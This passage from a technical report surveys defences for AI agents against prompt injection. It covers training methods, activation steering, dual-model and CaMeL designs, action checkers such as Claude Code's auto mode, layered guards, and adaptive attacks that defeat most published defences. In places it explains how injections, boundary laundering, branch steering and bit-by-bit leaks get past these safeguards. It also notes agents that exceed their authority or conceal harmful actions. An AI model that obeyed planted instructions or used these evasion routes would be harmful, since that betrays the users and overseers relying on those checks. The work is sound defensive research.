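KL measures how far *p*ᶜ has moved from *p*⁰, and α balances the two terms. The loss applies only to selected parts of the first solution, and only when that solution's answer was right and the new evidence was invalid. Applying it when the first answer was wrong would train the model to keep that answer.

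Training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with TRACER cut the success rate of attacks in retrieved documents from 65.5% to 6.1%. These attacks came from fixed templates. When Mishra and colleagues reworded them, 10.0% succeeded against the trained model and 62.7% against the original. When they designed attacks with TRACER in mind, the rates were 23.8% and 70.0%. Without an attack, the trained model solved 164 of 200 problems, while the original solved 151. When a document contained both useful evidence and an injection, the injection overturned 13.8% of correct answers, down from 58.1% before training.

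The model trained only on retrieved documents still failed in 26.5% of cases when the attack arrived as a message from another agent. Training on both documents and tool results lowered the average failure rate across four wrappers to 13.9%. The travel company should therefore train its reader on messages in the format its own generator uses.

TRACER may help less in that pipeline than in these tests, because its training lets the model try to solve each problem before it sees the attack. The travel company's reader usually cannot answer a question about a cancellation fee until it has seen the draft, so it has no earlier answer to return to.

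### Steering the model while it reads

All the methods so far require training. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) instead changes a model's internal activations while it reads. A language model represents every token as a vector at each layer. *Activation steering* adds or subtracts another vector at chosen layers to change the model's behaviour.

To find the right vector, Russinovich ran each model on closely matched episodes, some in which it followed an injected instruction and some in which it resisted. He averaged the model's internal vectors over the injected text in each group and took the difference between the averages. The result is a direction associated with treating text as an instruction. Because this direction might be a side effect of obedience rather than a cause, he tested it on new episodes. Subtracting it should make the model follow fewer injections, and adding it should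 have the opposite effect. On Llama-3.1-8B, adding it raised the share of injections followed from 13.5% to 55.8%. He rejected another direction that distinguished attacks well but had no effect on behaviour.

In use, the method changes the vector *h* of every token in a tool result to

*h*′ = ‖*h*‖ · (*h* − *c***d**) / ‖*h* − *c***d**‖

where **d** is the direction and *c* is a fixed amount for that model and layer. The division and multiplication restore the vector's original length. In an example with two dimensions, let **d** be (1, 0) and *c* be 3. A token at (3, 4) moves to (0, 4) and then, after rescaling, to (0, 5), so it no longer points along **d** at all. A harmless token that started at (0, 5) also moves, to about (−2.6, 4.3). The method needs no detector that an attacker could evade, but it disturbs legitimate text too.

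Russinovich tested it on 180 fixed attack cases from AgentDojo. The last column compares each model's performance on legitimate tasks with its own performance without steering.

| Model | Compromised without steering | Compromised with CounterSteer | Legitimate task performance retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 47.5% | 7.9% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 48.9% | 7.2% | 94.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.9% | 0.6% | 92.9% |
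| GLM-4.5-Air | 22.2% | 5.6% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.0% | 5.0% | 100% |

The 94.4% figure for gpt-oss-20b excludes differences in typographic characters that the benchmark counts as errors. With those differences included, the model retained 85.2%. The Llama result is less informative because that model completed only about a quarter of the legitimate tasks even without steering.

In adaptive tests, software rewrote each injection up to six times in response to the defended agent's behaviour. With steering, the attack success rate was 17.5% for gpt-oss-20b and 18.8% for Qwen3-30B, compared with 67.3% and 73.0% without it. The adaptive tests did not include Gemma or GLM.

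The method is weaker when the attacker changes a detail of a legitimate action. If the customer has asked to move a booking and the hotel owner's text supplies the name of the new hotel, the reader calls the right tool with the wrong value. Russinovich tried 24 wordings of this kind of attack on each of 18 cases with gpt-oss-20b. At least one wording worked in 13 cases with steering and in all 18 without it. With a SecAlign-trained version of the model, at least one wording worked in only 1 case, though SecAlign's training had included similar wordings.

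His measurements suggest why steering does worse here. Simple classifiers could barely predict whether the model would adopt the attacker's value from its representation of the hostile text, but they predicted this well from its representation at the point where it wrote that value. Before writing the value, the model had often quoted the hostile sentence in its own reasoning, and CounterSteer does not directly change text that the model writes.

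To use CounterSteer, the travel company would need a model whose internal values it can change, which rules out most commercial services. It would also have to label the draft as a tool result, since the method leaves the user's message untouched.

### What would help a guard

These studies tested models that carry out tasks, so any benefit to a guard is a prediction. A guard has to notice a hostile instruction, whereas a summariser can ignore it. SecAlign trains a model to prefer the response it would give if the injection were absent, which may discourage the model from mentioning the injection. That would fit Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's finding that SecAlign-70B flagged far fewer hostile emails than the Llama model. A developer could instead build preference pairs in which the preferred response is the correct verdict and the rejected one is the verdict requested in the draft.

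LocalAlign's near-miss examples are well suited to training a guard, since "safe" and "unsafe" are both plausible answers to the guard's question. InstruCoT's list of instructions would also be useful to a guard, and a human reviewer could check the list. Jatmo's approach fits a guard that always applies the same policy and so has only one task to learn. It would not suit a guard like gpt-oss-safeguard, which has to follow whatever policy the developer writes.

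CounterSteer looks less suitable for a guard because it weakens the signal that a passage is an instruction, which is part of what an injection detector needs to recognise. gpt-oss-20b's accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by 10.8 percentage points when Russinovich placed the questions inside steered text. A similar loss would matter more for a guard than for an agent, because the guard's whole task is to judge the steered text, while an agent can do much of its reasoning outside it.

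Most of this training would do little to prevent distraction, because distraction involves no instruction. TRACER's token-by-token loss could address distraction more directly. A developer could have the guard judge a harmful draft, then add a polite ending or an unrelated passage to the draft and penalise any shift away from the correct verdict.

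## Limiting what the second model receives

Training makes the travel company's reader less likely to obey the hotel owner's text, but adaptive attacks still got past most of the trained models. A developer can instead arrange the pipeline so that hostile text never reaches the model with the tools.

### Willison's dual-model design

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting an assistant into two models and a piece of ordinary software called the controller. The *privileged model* receives the user's request, decides what to do and can call tools. The *quarantined model* reads untrusted text and has no tools. The controller runs the tools, stores their results as named variables and passes messages between the models.

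Suppose a user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model has the controller fetch the email and store it as $VAR1, then requests a summary of $VAR1. The controller puts the email's text into the quarantined model's prompt and stores the answer as $VAR2. The privileged model then has the controller display $VAR2 to the user. The privileged model receives only the variable names, not the text of the email or the summary, so an instruction in the email can corrupt the summary but cannot cause a tool call.

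Willison expected the quarantined model to misbehave at any moment, so the design does not rely on its good behaviour. Its output stays hidden unless the model sorts a text into one of a fixed set of categories, in which case the controller can verify that the output is one of those categories and pass it on.

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and one mistake that leaks untrusted text to the privileged model removes the protection.

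### The travel pipeline compared with this design

The travel company's generator resembles the quarantined model because it reads web pages and has no tools. It could even be unaligned. The reader resembles the privileged model because it can change bookings. But the reader receives the generator's draft as free text, which Willison's design forbids. He specifically warned against chaining models this way.

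To follow the design, the company would have the reader plan its actions from the customer's question alone. The controller would store the draft as a variable and display it to the customer without showing it to the reader. The reader is also supposed to check the draft, which it could no longer do, so the company could give that job to a guard model without tools. The guard would be quarantined, and only its verdict would leave the quarantine. A hostile draft might still get the wrong verdict, but it could not use the guard to change a booking.

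The customer would still see the draft, so a false statement or a fraudulent link in it could do harm without any tool call. Willison recommended displaying only links to approved addresses, partly because a link or an image can send private data to an attacker. The design also treats everything in the user's request as trusted, including any hostile text the user has pasted into it.

### Numbers, yes-or-no answers and fixed choices

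A privileged model often needs information from the untrusted text. For example, the reader can't check whether a new hotel fits the customer's budget without the hotel's price. *Better Privilege Separation for Agents by Restricting Data Types* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) extends Willison's exception to such cases. In its *type-directed* separation, the quarantined model can send the privileged model integers, decimal numbers, booleans (true or false) and choices from a list that the developer wrote in advance. Free text can leave the quarantined model only as a variable whose contents the privileged model never receives.

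One way to compare these channels is by capacity, the most information one message can carry. A message with *N* possible values carries at most log₂ *N* bits, so a text of *n* characters from an alphabet of *A* characters carries at most *n* · log₂ *A* bits.

| What crosses | Possible values | Maximum capacity |
|---|---|---|
| A boolean | 2 | 1 bit |
| A choice from eight options | 8 | 3 bits |
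| A whole-number score from 0 to 10 | 11 | about 3.5 bits |
| A 30-character name made of letters, digits and underscores | 63³⁰ | about 180 bits |
| 200 free characters from the 95 on a standard keyboard | 95²⁰⁰ | about 1,300 bits |

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, suggest that a coding agent could read outside documentation only as a strictly formatted list of functions, with names limited to 30 characters, for instance. Willison (2025), in a post with the same title, doubted that this was safe, because a function's name can spell out a command.

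When several values are passed to the second model, their capacities add up. Five booleans carry 5 bits, and a list of numbers with no maximum length can carry an unlimited amount of information. A long enough series of numbers can encode any text, although Jacob and colleagues' argument that a number cannot express an instruction is plausible for a model that expects a price. A developer can avoid relying on that argument by fixing the range of each number and the length of each list.

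A low capacity limits what an attacker can express, but not the damage from a wrong value. An attacker needs only one bit to tell the reader that a cancellation is free when it is not.

### Three agents with restricted data types

Jacob and colleagues built three agents with and without this separation and tested each against a single prepared attack.

The shopping agent chooses among products with customer reviews. In the protected version, a quarantined model reads each review and returns one integer for how strongly the review supports the product and another for how relevant the review is. The privileged model receives the medians, so one hostile review can have little effect.

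The calendar agent arranges meetings by email. Its quarantined model reads the other person's replies and returns proposed time slots from a fixed list, while any description of the meeting stays in a hidden variable. The model with access to the user's calendar never sees the emails.

The third agent repairs software. Its quarantined model reads a bug report and returns only the number of a file and the lines that contain the bug. The privileged model then writes the repair without seeing the report.

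| Agent | Tasks completed, unprotected | Tasks completed, protected | Attack success, unprotected | Attack success, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 49.7% | 14.6% | 94.3% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the design, since the privileged models never received the hostile instructions. They apply only to the kinds of attack that the tests counted. The bug-fixing test counted an attack as successful only if the agent's final changes created a particular unwanted file, so it would not have counted an attack that made the quarantined model return the wrong line numbers. The privileged model also reads the source code directly, so it could still encounter an instruction planted in a code file, like some of those in INFUSE.

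The shopping and calendar agents needed only a few numbers or time slots, so they lost no utility. The bug-fixing agent received only a file number and some line numbers, which leave out most of what a bug report explains, and it completed far fewer tasks. The attack may account for some of that loss, because the protected agent's score appears to come from runs with the attack in the bug report and the unprotected agent's from runs without it.

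The travel company's task is closer to the first two. The reader could receive prices, dates and hotels from the company's own list without any text from the web pages.

### CaMeL on one email task

A variable's contents can be unsafe to use even if they are hidden from the privileged model. If the quarantined model extracts an email address from a hostile document, it may return the attacker's address, and the privileged model may then send a private file to that address. Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) adds a check on where data came from and where it may go.

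Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting. The privileged model sees only this request. It turns the request into a short program in a restricted form of Python, roughly as follows:

```
email = get_last_email()
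address = ask_quarantined("Which address is Bob's?", email, type=EmailAddress)
send_email(to=address, text="Reminder: we meet tomorrow.")
```

The program is complete before any model reads the email, so nothing in the email can add a step to it. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program line by line. It fetches the email and labels the data with its source and who may read it.

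On the next line, the quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. It has no tools, and its answer must have the form of an email address. The interpreter marks the address as untrusted because it was derived from the email.

The interpreter applies a security policy to the call before it sends anything. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes the policy as a Python function that examines the tool call and its arguments, then allows or denies the call and gives a reason. In this example, the policy allows sending only to a trusted recipient. If the user's settings list the address as trusted, Bob gets his reminder. If a hostile email has led the quarantined model to return the attacker's address, the system asks the user for approval instead of sending the message, and the interpreter does not have to recognise the email as an attack.

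A policy judges one call at a time, which *CaMeLoT* treats as a limitation. For example, the travel company might want a rule that the reader never cancels one booking before confirming another, which involves several calls.

### Costs of CaMeL

Somebody has to write and maintain the policies. If the policies often require users' approval, users may start to approve everything. The CaMeL paper acknowledges both problems in a passage that Willison quotes.

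The policies can also block legitimate work. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each. With the policy checks on, CaMeL completed 18 of 48 runs (37.5%) on each of the two models tested, about half as many as with the checks off. No attack succeeded with the checks on, while some did without them. Not all of the attacked runs finished, so the security result covers only part of the planned test.

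Restrictive labels are one reason for the lost utility. In the simplest scheme, a model's answer counts as untrusted if anything in its prompt was untrusted, even if that material did not affect the answer. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), which presents a related system called FIDES, acknowledges that this may be too conservative. FIDES can make an exception for booleans and short lists of choices because they can carry little influence, though its developers did not use the exception in their own evaluation. Garby and colleagues object that when such a value passes, a reviewer cannot tell whether it was harmless or a leak.

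Much of CaMeL's protection does not depend on policies. Garby and colleagues paired each banking task with nine attacks, for 144 combinations. In 97 of these, the attack required a tool call or file access that a program for the user's task would never contain. CaMeL generally stops such attacks because it writes the program before reading the data.

That early planning has drawbacks, however. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL without policies on AssetOpsBench, in which one agent delegates professional tasks to four specialists. Task success fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The researchers also had to document the format of every tool's output, because the privileged model writes code to process that output before seeing any of it.

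CaMeL also uses more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, the median task needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as with no defence. Some of the added computation may be avoidable, since the quarantined model has an easier job and can be smaller. It could also run on the user's device, which would keep private emails from the company that hosts the privileged model.

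### Protected agents joined by free text

Peters-Gill and colleagues also tested whether several agents remain safe together if each one uses CaMeL. They built a system from an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, all running on GPT-5.2. The user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The database contained a hostile instruction to send the same data to an outside email address.

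The instruction did not change the programs that the orchestrator and the database agent wrote. But the orchestrator inserted the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The notification agent's privileged model read the hostile instruction there and planned an extra step that emailed the data to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *boundary laundering*, because untrusted data becomes a trusted instruction when it passes between agents. The travel company's draft could cause the same failure if the reader treats it as part of the customer's request.

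Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into an instruction and a set of variables. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, so data derived from tool output can be passed only in the variables, which the receiving agent's privileged model cannot read. They tested it on a version of AgentDojo that divides each task among several agents, with 949 attacked runs for each model and setting.

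| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All the attacks that succeeded against individually protected agents involved boundary laundering. They were rare on this benchmark, but its attacks were not designed to exploit that weakness. On AssetOpsBench, multi-CaMeL lowered task success by a further 3.2 points on average.

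The two strongest models left little for either defence to prevent. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that GPT-5.5's score of zero may reflect the attacks in the benchmark and does not show that the model would resist stronger, adaptive ones. A developer who accepts CaMeL's drawbacks with such a model mainly gains protection against attacks that the benchmark lacks.

### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues include these ideas among six patterns for building agents. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action.

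| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Submit a request that selects the wrong action |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside text | Alter the content of a planned call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted result, which the system then combines with the others | Make a document produce a false result |
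| Dual model | The privileged model handles only the names of variables | Corrupt the contents of a variable |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | Corrupt data that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Use other text that remains in the prompt |

CaMeL uses the code-then-execute pattern and adds policies on data. Jacob and colleagues describe their method as combining the dual-model and map-reduce patterns. RobustRAG's vote is similar to map-reduce.

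Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider the dual-model and code-then-execute patterns suitable for a booking assistant, the closest of their ten applications to the travel company's. They report no experiments, so their comparison can guide design but does not measure how well each pattern works.

### False values, permitted actions and plans that depend on text

A hostile page can still supply a false value of a permitted type. If the page lists a price of 80 euros for a room that costs 180, the reader receives a valid number and may book the room. In an example from Jacob and colleagues, an attacker could post many negative comments about a company to mislead a trading system that follows social media. Taking a median or a majority vote across sources helps only if most of them are honest.

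Untrusted data can also select among actions that the plan permits, which Peters-Gill and colleagues call *branch steering*. Suppose the reader's program moves a booking to another hotel if the original has closed. A false report of a closure would trigger the move even though the program ran as written.

Some tasks require the agent to do what a document says. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to read a file and make the payment it describes. If an attacker has replaced the file, the agent may pay the attacker. Garby and colleagues report that this was one of only two injections that succeeded in the evaluation by CaMeL's developers, and that the developers considered it outside the threats CaMeL addresses.

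Garby and colleagues' agent, Randori, lets a program declare a particular untrusted value trusted, a step they call *endorsement*. On the banking tasks, Randori completed about twice as many runs as CaMeL did with its policies on, and 2 of 1,296 attack attempts succeeded, both involving the payment file. With endorsement turned off, Randori blocked this attack but also couldn't make legitimate payments of this kind.

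A document can also determine which tools CaMeL calls. When another task asked it to follow a file's instructions precisely, CaMeL without policies wrote a loop that could call any tool the file specified. Coding agents often have to decide their next step from what they have just read, which may be one reason the CaMeL-style control in INFUSE had no clear benefit.

The other successful injection in the CaMeL developers' evaluation was in a travel task. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes the same outcome with a different system, TACIT. The user asked to book one hotel, whose reviews contained an attacker's recommendation for another. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews to the user, and the benchmark counted the mention of the other hotel as a successful attack. TACIT's developers reasonably attribute this to the benchmark's scoring, since their policy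 allows the agent to show public reviews to the user, although the mention would still have benefited a hotel owner who wanted publicity.

The software that enforces the separation may have flaws too. Garby and colleagues describe a way to extract a secret from CaMeL one bit at a time, by making repeated attempts and observing whether the policy blocks each one. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists such indirect leaks as one of three gaps, along with trust in the user's initial prompt and manipulation of the output.

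### Checkers that do not see untrusted text

Two companies use a weaker form of separation in their products. The agent that acts still reads untrusted text, and injected instructions can still divert it, but a second model checks its actions without seeing that text.

Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, credits the dual-model design and CaMeL as inspirations for Chrome's User Alignment Critic. The critic receives only metadata about a proposed action and approves or vetoes it. After a veto, it gives the planning model feedback for revising the plan, and repeated failures can return control to the user. A related check decides which websites the agent may use for a task, also without seeing untrusted page content. Parker gives no error rates for either check.

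Auto mode in Claude Code replaces most requests for the user's approval with a model's judgement. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes tool results, where hostile text usually enters, and the agent's own explanations, which might persuade the model to approve a dangerous action. Meta's AlignmentCheck, by contrast, reads the agent's reasoning.

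Anthropic also tested the checker with more and with less information. When the checker also saw the agent's messages and the tool results, it did worse on a set of real cases in which the agent had exceeded its authority. When it saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

The checker first makes a quick yes-or-no decision. If that flags an action, the model reasons about it before giving a final verdict.

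| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions missed (52 real actions) | Data theft missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick decision only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only flagged actions, so it can remove false alarms but cannot catch actions the first stage missed. The 17% figure is imprecise because it is based on about nine actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Li and Zhao described this same difficulty with authority.

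Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the checker with human reviewers. In a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one approval request per session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. In separate tests with attacks that Apollo Research had inserted into records of coding sessions, the checker missed 12% of the attacks before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterward.

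Another firm, Trajectory Labs, made 720 injection attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But on average only 0.09% of attempts succeeded when the models ran without auto mode or other added safeguards, so the test is weak evidence of how well the checker works. Auto mode also scans tool results for injections and warns the agent about them, so even a larger difference would not have measured the checker's effect alone.

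Removing tool results does not completely isolate the checker, because a script or email inside a tool call could still contain hostile text.

Hiding the text also removes evidence about where a value came from. In Anthropic's example, an agent tries to cancel a computing job the user never named, and the checker cannot determine whether the agent looked up the job's identifier or invented it. In the travel pipeline, a similar checker would receive the customer's request for a better hotel and the reader's attempt to book the hotel owner's property. It could not determine whether the reader had compared several hotels or followed the planted instruction.

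## Repeated attacks, combined layers and the limits of filtering

Every check described so far misses some attacks, so the travel company might combine a guard model that judges the draft with a reader trained to ignore embedded instructions. How much this helps depends on whether both fail on the same attacks and on how often an attacker can try.

### Two layers

Suppose the guard misses 8% of hostile drafts, and the reader would obey 5% of them if it received them all. An attack succeeds only if the guard misses it and the reader then obeys it:

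P(both fail) = P(guard misses) · P(reader obeys | guard misses)

If the failures are independent, the reader is no more likely to obey a draft that the guard misses than any other draft, and the attack success rate is 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.004, or 0.4%. But if the guard misses every draft that the reader would obey, 5% of attacks succeed, the same as without the guard. Testing the two models separately would give the same 8% and 5% in both cases, so only a test of the whole pipeline can distinguish the two cases.

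Adding a second layer increases false alarms. If each layer wrongly stops 1% of harmless drafts and their errors are independent, the two together stop 1.99%.

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured how far such failures overlap, using 560 agent actions that a safe system should block. One layer was a set of 174 fixed rules that search an action's text for dangerous patterns. The other four layers were language models acting as judges, three of them Claude models and one recorded as GPT-5.5.

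| Pair of layers | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Actually missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Yang converts such results into a number of equivalent independent layers,

*n* = ln(P_joint) / ln(*g*)

where P_joint is the share of dangerous actions that every layer misses and *g* is the geometric mean of the layers' separate miss rates. For the two judges, *g* is 0.105 and *n* is about 1.3, so the second judge is worth roughly a third of an independent layer. For the rules and the judge, *n* is about 2.1.

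If the travel company's guard and reader overlapped as much as those two judges, *g* would be √(0.08 × 0.05), or 0.063, and the joint failure rate would be 0.063 to the power 1.3, or about 2.8%. That is seven times the 0.4% expected if the two failed independently. The real overlap could be smaller, since a guard and a reader do different jobs.

A layer's accuracy when tested alone poorly predicted what it added to the other layers. Adding rules for cloud computing cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting referrals to a human as misses, but the new rules caught nothing that any combination of three judges had let through. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 85.7% of dangerous actions when used alone, but it caught a few that three judges had all missed.

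The rules did well, but their developers had tuned or patched them on most of the test material. On a separate collection that the rules did not target, they missed 52.9% of dangerous actions, and their overlap with the judges was about midway between independence and the maximum possible. Yang also used no adaptive attacker, and someone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them.

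### Why models make the same mistakes

Guards that share training data or a base model are likely to share mistakes. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025) reports simulations with real data in which errors coincided most when models shared algorithms, training data or an underlying foundation model.

Buying the two models from different companies doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In Yang's test, all six pairs of judges, including those from different companies, overlapped significantly in their misses when referrals counted as misses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more closely correlated errors, even when their architectures and developers differed. The 60% figure supports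 the idea that models reason alike, but it doesn't estimate how often two guards would fail together. It covers only questions that both models got wrong, and two guards that can answer only "safe" or "unsafe" always agree when both are wrong.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports a similar trend after correcting for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. More capable models made more similar mistakes, and the trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models. If the trend continues, replacing both the guard and the reader with better models would lower each one's error rate, but a larger share of their errors might overlap.

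Some attacks may be hard for any model to recognise, even if the models share no training. Yang tried to isolate this effect and found that difficulty accounted for between 32% and 62% of the overlap between judges, depending on how the analysis measured difficulty and counted misses. Whatever the cause, the travel company is more likely to catch what a language model misses by adding a layer that works differently, such as software that checks each booking change against fixed rules, than by adding another language model.

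### Repeated attempts

Now suppose that a single attempt against the whole pipeline succeeds with probability *p*. If attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of *N* succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

With *p* = 0.5% and *N* = 100, this is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%.

| Success per attempt | At least one success in 10 attempts | In 100 attempts | In 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
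| 0.05% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.4% |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.4% | 99.3% |
| 8.5% | 58.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If each attempt is ten times less likely to succeed, an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts. This may be a serious obstacle for someone who types every attempt by hand, but much less of one for the hotel owner, who gets another attempt whenever a customer's question retrieves the hotel's page.

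Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can overstate or understate the risk. If a text fails because the model reliably recognises it, sending it again will probably fail too. In the extreme case, 0.5% of situations might always be vulnerable and the rest never. A hundred attempts in one situation would then be no more likely to produce a success than a single attempt, and the formula would greatly overstate the risk.

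An attacker who learns from failures can do better than the formula predicts. Even without seeing the pipeline, the hotel owner gets some feedback, because a successful attack produces a booking, and the owner can then keep using the text that worked. The company can learn too, for example by removing a page from its index after the guard flags it several times.

### A public competition

A public competition provides evidence of both effects. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, a rate of 3.2%. Success rates by model ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

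The organisers built 41 scenarios in which an agent used tools, edited code or operated a computer through its screen. Participants controlled part of one outside source, such as an email. They could see the conversation up to that point and knew which harmful action they had to trigger. An attack succeeded only if the agent took that action and finished with a reply that concealed it.

The organisers asked companies to switch off any external guards, so these rates describe the models alone. They regard the rates as an upper bound on what a single attempt could achieve in practice, because real attackers usually know less about the conversation. But an attack counted only if it was also concealed, so the rates are lower than the rate of diversion. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and in roughly half of those its reply also met the requirements. If the travel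 company's reader moved a booking to the wrong hotel and then admitted it, the admission would help, but the attack would still have diverted the reader.

The results for Claude Opus 4.5 show that attempts are far from independent. Participants made about 12,000 attempts in 37 scenarios, an average of 324 per scenario. If every attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, about 80% of the scenarios, or roughly 30, would have had at least one success, but only 13 did. Participants did not spread their attempts evenly, which may explain part of the gap, but some scenarios were probably much harder than others.

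Texts that had already succeeded, however, were much more dangerous than a typical attempt. Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of them against the models they had originally defeated, and the texts that had defeated Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time. For Claude Opus 4.5, a text that had worked once was therefore around a hundred times as likely to work as an average attempt. One group of nearly identical texts worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models.

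Placing a weaker guard model behind a stronger one may add little protection against the most skilled attackers. Attacks that had defeated Claude Opus 4.5 worked against each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time, whereas no attack selected from those that had defeated Qwen3 VL worked against Claude Opus 4.5. If guards behave like these agents, text that gets past a strong guard will often get past a weaker one behind it.

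### Newer results from Beam

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) gives figures for more recent models. Beam is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its weights. Reflection AI tested it and ten other models on its own versions of two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn. Each attack planted the same kind of message in a tool result, written as if it came from the user. Reflection AI then repeated the tests with a short policy in the developer's prompt that told the agent to treat tool results as data and ignore any instructions in them.

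| Attack success | AgentDojo version, no policy | AgentDojo version, policy | AgentDyn version, no policy | AgentDyn version, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam | 3.1% | 0.3% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Muse Glimmer | 3.0% | 0.0% | 17.0% | 0.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.5% | 5.2% | 38.6% | 11.6% |
| Inkling 1T | 43.4% | 1.1% | 45.4% | 4.6% |

The policy is part of the agent's own prompt, so these figures, unlike those for Claude Code's auto mode, were measured without an external guard. With the policy, Beam's completion of legitimate tasks changed little, falling by 1.0 point on one benchmark and rising by 1.7 on the other. As in INFUSE, plain instructions greatly reduced the success of a fixed attack.

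No attacks succeeded against Beam in 560 attacked episodes on the AgentDyn version. Even if the episodes were independent, a true success rate of 0.5% would produce that result about 6% of the time. The test therefore can't confidently rule out a 0.5% rate, which would give an attacker a 39% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts. Reflection AI also states that the tests do not measure resistance to attackers who adapt their messages to the model or the policy.

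The security firm Gray Swan ran a separate test in which an automated attacker made up to 200 attempts in each scenario, including 85 scenarios involving indirect prompt injection. Gray Swan measured both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios in which at least one did. Individual attempts rarely succeeded, but repeated attempts could find a successful attack in most scenarios in several categories, including injection. The attacker had been trained against Claude models, so its results are a poor basis for ranking Beam against other models.

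### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

A low attack success rate against fixed attacks may poorly predict how a defence performs against an attacker who has studied it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, some for prompt injection and others for jailbreaks, with attacks adjusted to each one. The original evaluations of most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero.

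| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Markers distinguish sources of text | over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | The prompt repeats the user's request after outside text | over 95% |
| RPO | An optimised prompt discourages harmful answers | 96–98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Training with separate inputs for prompt and data | every case tested |
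| Meta-SecAlign | Training on preferred and rejected responses | 96% |
| Protect AI, Prompt Guard and Model Armor | Detectors screen the text | over 90% each |
| PIGuard | A detector that relies less on typical attack words | 71% |
| DataSentinel | A detector checks whether a model still outputs a secret key | every case tested |
| MELON | A second run without the user's request exposes injected actions | 76–95% |

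With AgentDojo's standard attacks, Nasr and colleagues had measured attack success rates as low as 1% for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. Meta-SecAlign's developers had reported 2% on the same benchmark. The range for MELON runs from 76%, when the attacker knew nothing about the defence, to 95%, when the attacker had full knowledge of it.

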